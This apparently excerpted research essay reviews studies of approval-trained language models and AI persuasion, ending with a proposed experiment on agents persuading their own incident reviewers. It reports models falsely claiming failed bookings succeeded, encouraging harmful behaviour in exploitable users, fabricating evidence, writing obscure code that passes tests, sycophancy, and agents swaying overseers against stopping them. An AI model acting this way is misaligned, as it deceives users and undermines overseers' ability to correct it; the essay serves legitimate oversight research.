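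Developers cannot know reviewers' beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré prove that a less exact model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if it meets the same completeness condition. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this. Their method assumes that the value of each feature stays fixed, so it could correct for a reviewer who doesn't know about a leak, but not for a reviewer the system has persuaded that leaks are harmless.

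### Training on approval, from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, two experiments tested what happens when developers train a model on people's approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model's booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a setting that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so, while treating everyone else properly. This happened even when those users made up only 2% of the total.

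Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. A language model played the users, and the researchers decided which of them would reward harmful advice. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find such users if they exist, but not how many there are.

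In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers to questions about long passages, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge programs. The evaluators practised first, earned more for correct judgments, and had three minutes per answer or ten per program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. With a reward model built for the reading task, evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Their approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models learned to invent supporting evidence and to write code that was harder to read but passed simple tests.

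These evaluators had no reason to lie, so a strategyproof rule would not have helped. Adding evaluators could have increased errors, because majority voting reduces errors only when each voter is right more often than wrong. If three people independently judged each wrong answer with the measured error rates and the majority decided, the panel would approve 37% of wrong answers before RLHF and 72% after it.

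Both teams used models with seven or eight billion parameters that are now far out of date, but the concern soon extended to deployed products. In 2025, OpenAI attributed a lapse in a model's behaviour to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite that episode in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and work out when such training makes a model more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to agree with a user's false belief.

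In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies a response's original probability by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores, and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and agreeing responses score one point higher than corrections. Training with β = 1 raises that share to 54%, and β = 2 raises it to 76%. If corrections scored one point higher instead, β = 1 would lower it to 14%. When scores vary within each group, sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when the average of e^(β × score) is higher for agreeing responses than for corrections.

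Shapira and colleagues measured this gap in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken opinion, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers also drew several responses from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more responses, the result became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

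The gap comes from the comparisons people supply. Labelers may prefer responses that support the user, or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when people judge answers to their own questions, as users who click a thumbs-up do, but they have not tested this. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example, this penalty is one point, which returns the share to 30%. To apply it, a developer needs a reliable way to detect when a response endorses a false belief.

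A sycophantic model adapts to opinions that reviewers already hold. On an incident panel, it would blame the network when talking to a reviewer who suspects a network fault, and blame the agent when talking to a reviewer who suspects the agent. Both reviewers would vote honestly, but with more confidence than the evidence supports.

### Reviewers who contradict themselves

People are easier to influence when they have no settled opinion. To test how settled annotators' opinions are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. In one dataset, annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and in 36% of the pairs of similar prompts, the same person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In another dataset, someone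 scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, which is why removing the inconsistent annotators changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 will rarely contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

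If wording alone can move a rating that far, an agent that writes its own approval requests can influence reviewers without arguing with them. The finding also complicates the earlier suggestion that operators look for tactical voting by comparing live votes with answers about past incidents, because some of any difference will be ordinary inconsistency. An operator can estimate how much by asking reviewers the same question twice when nothing is at stake.

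### One conversation against eight weeks

The strongest evidence that AI systems can change what people want comes from politics and fundraising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and had time to prepare, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

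The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were bad at spotting the inaccurate ones.

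A channel could apply the same limit to an agent that argues for its own approval. The agent could still sway its judges, because the debaters that the AI tied with under this limit moved opinion by 9.7 points. A panel that has to decide within minutes would also act on the full effect, before opinions drift back. Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

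Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much smaller effect when the persuasion was hidden in everyday use. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

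| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, it raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the argument. But this rarity does not fully explain its weak effect. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more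 biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

This is somewhat reassuring about an assistant that a reviewer uses for other work and that occasionally slips in a remark about trusting AI agents. It is much less reassuring about approval requests, because every request gives the agent a chance to address the subject that matters. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a slanted view and others a balanced one. The slant moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about half as much as the open conversation, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A reviewer who has to read an agent's incident summary also doesn't choose the subject, and the summary may be slanted.

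### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tested whether an AI system can persuade trained reviewers about its own conduct. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the persuasion of human auditors as a danger, but their participants were members of the public discussing policy. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which most people have no firm view. An engineer who regularly reads agent logs may be harder to persuade, since the engineer can check the facts and knows that the agent has an interest in the verdict. But the agent may have far more information about what it did than any reviewer can check in ten minutes.

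Wen and colleagues came closest, because their evaluators judged a model's own answers and programs. But the evaluators could inspect this work in full, and did not have to establish what an agent had done over several hours, argue with it, or decide whether to stop it.

A direct test would use recorded agent runs in which the researchers know what happened, half of them with a planted violation such as a data leak. Experienced reviewers who had passed a test on reading logs would decide whether each agent should continue. One group would get only the logs. Three other groups would also get either an independent engineer's summary, the agent's own summary, or a live conversation with the agent. Only some of the agents would have had training that rewarded approval.

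The researchers should count approvals of harmful and harmless runs separately. An informative summary raises approval of harmless runs and lowers approval of harmful ones, while a persuasive but uninformative one raises both. Each group would need about 290 independent judgments to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in approval of harmful runs. It would need more if each reviewer judged several runs.

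For every run, reviewers should also say what the agent did and whether an agent that did this should be allowed to continue. A month later, they would judge new runs from the logs alone, which would show whether any leniency had lasted. If the agent's summary wins extra approvals only from reviewers who get the facts wrong, reviewers need better access to the facts and more time to check them. If it also wins over reviewers who describe the leak correctly, the agent has changed their standards. The organisation would then need to write down what counts as unacceptable before the agent submits its summary.
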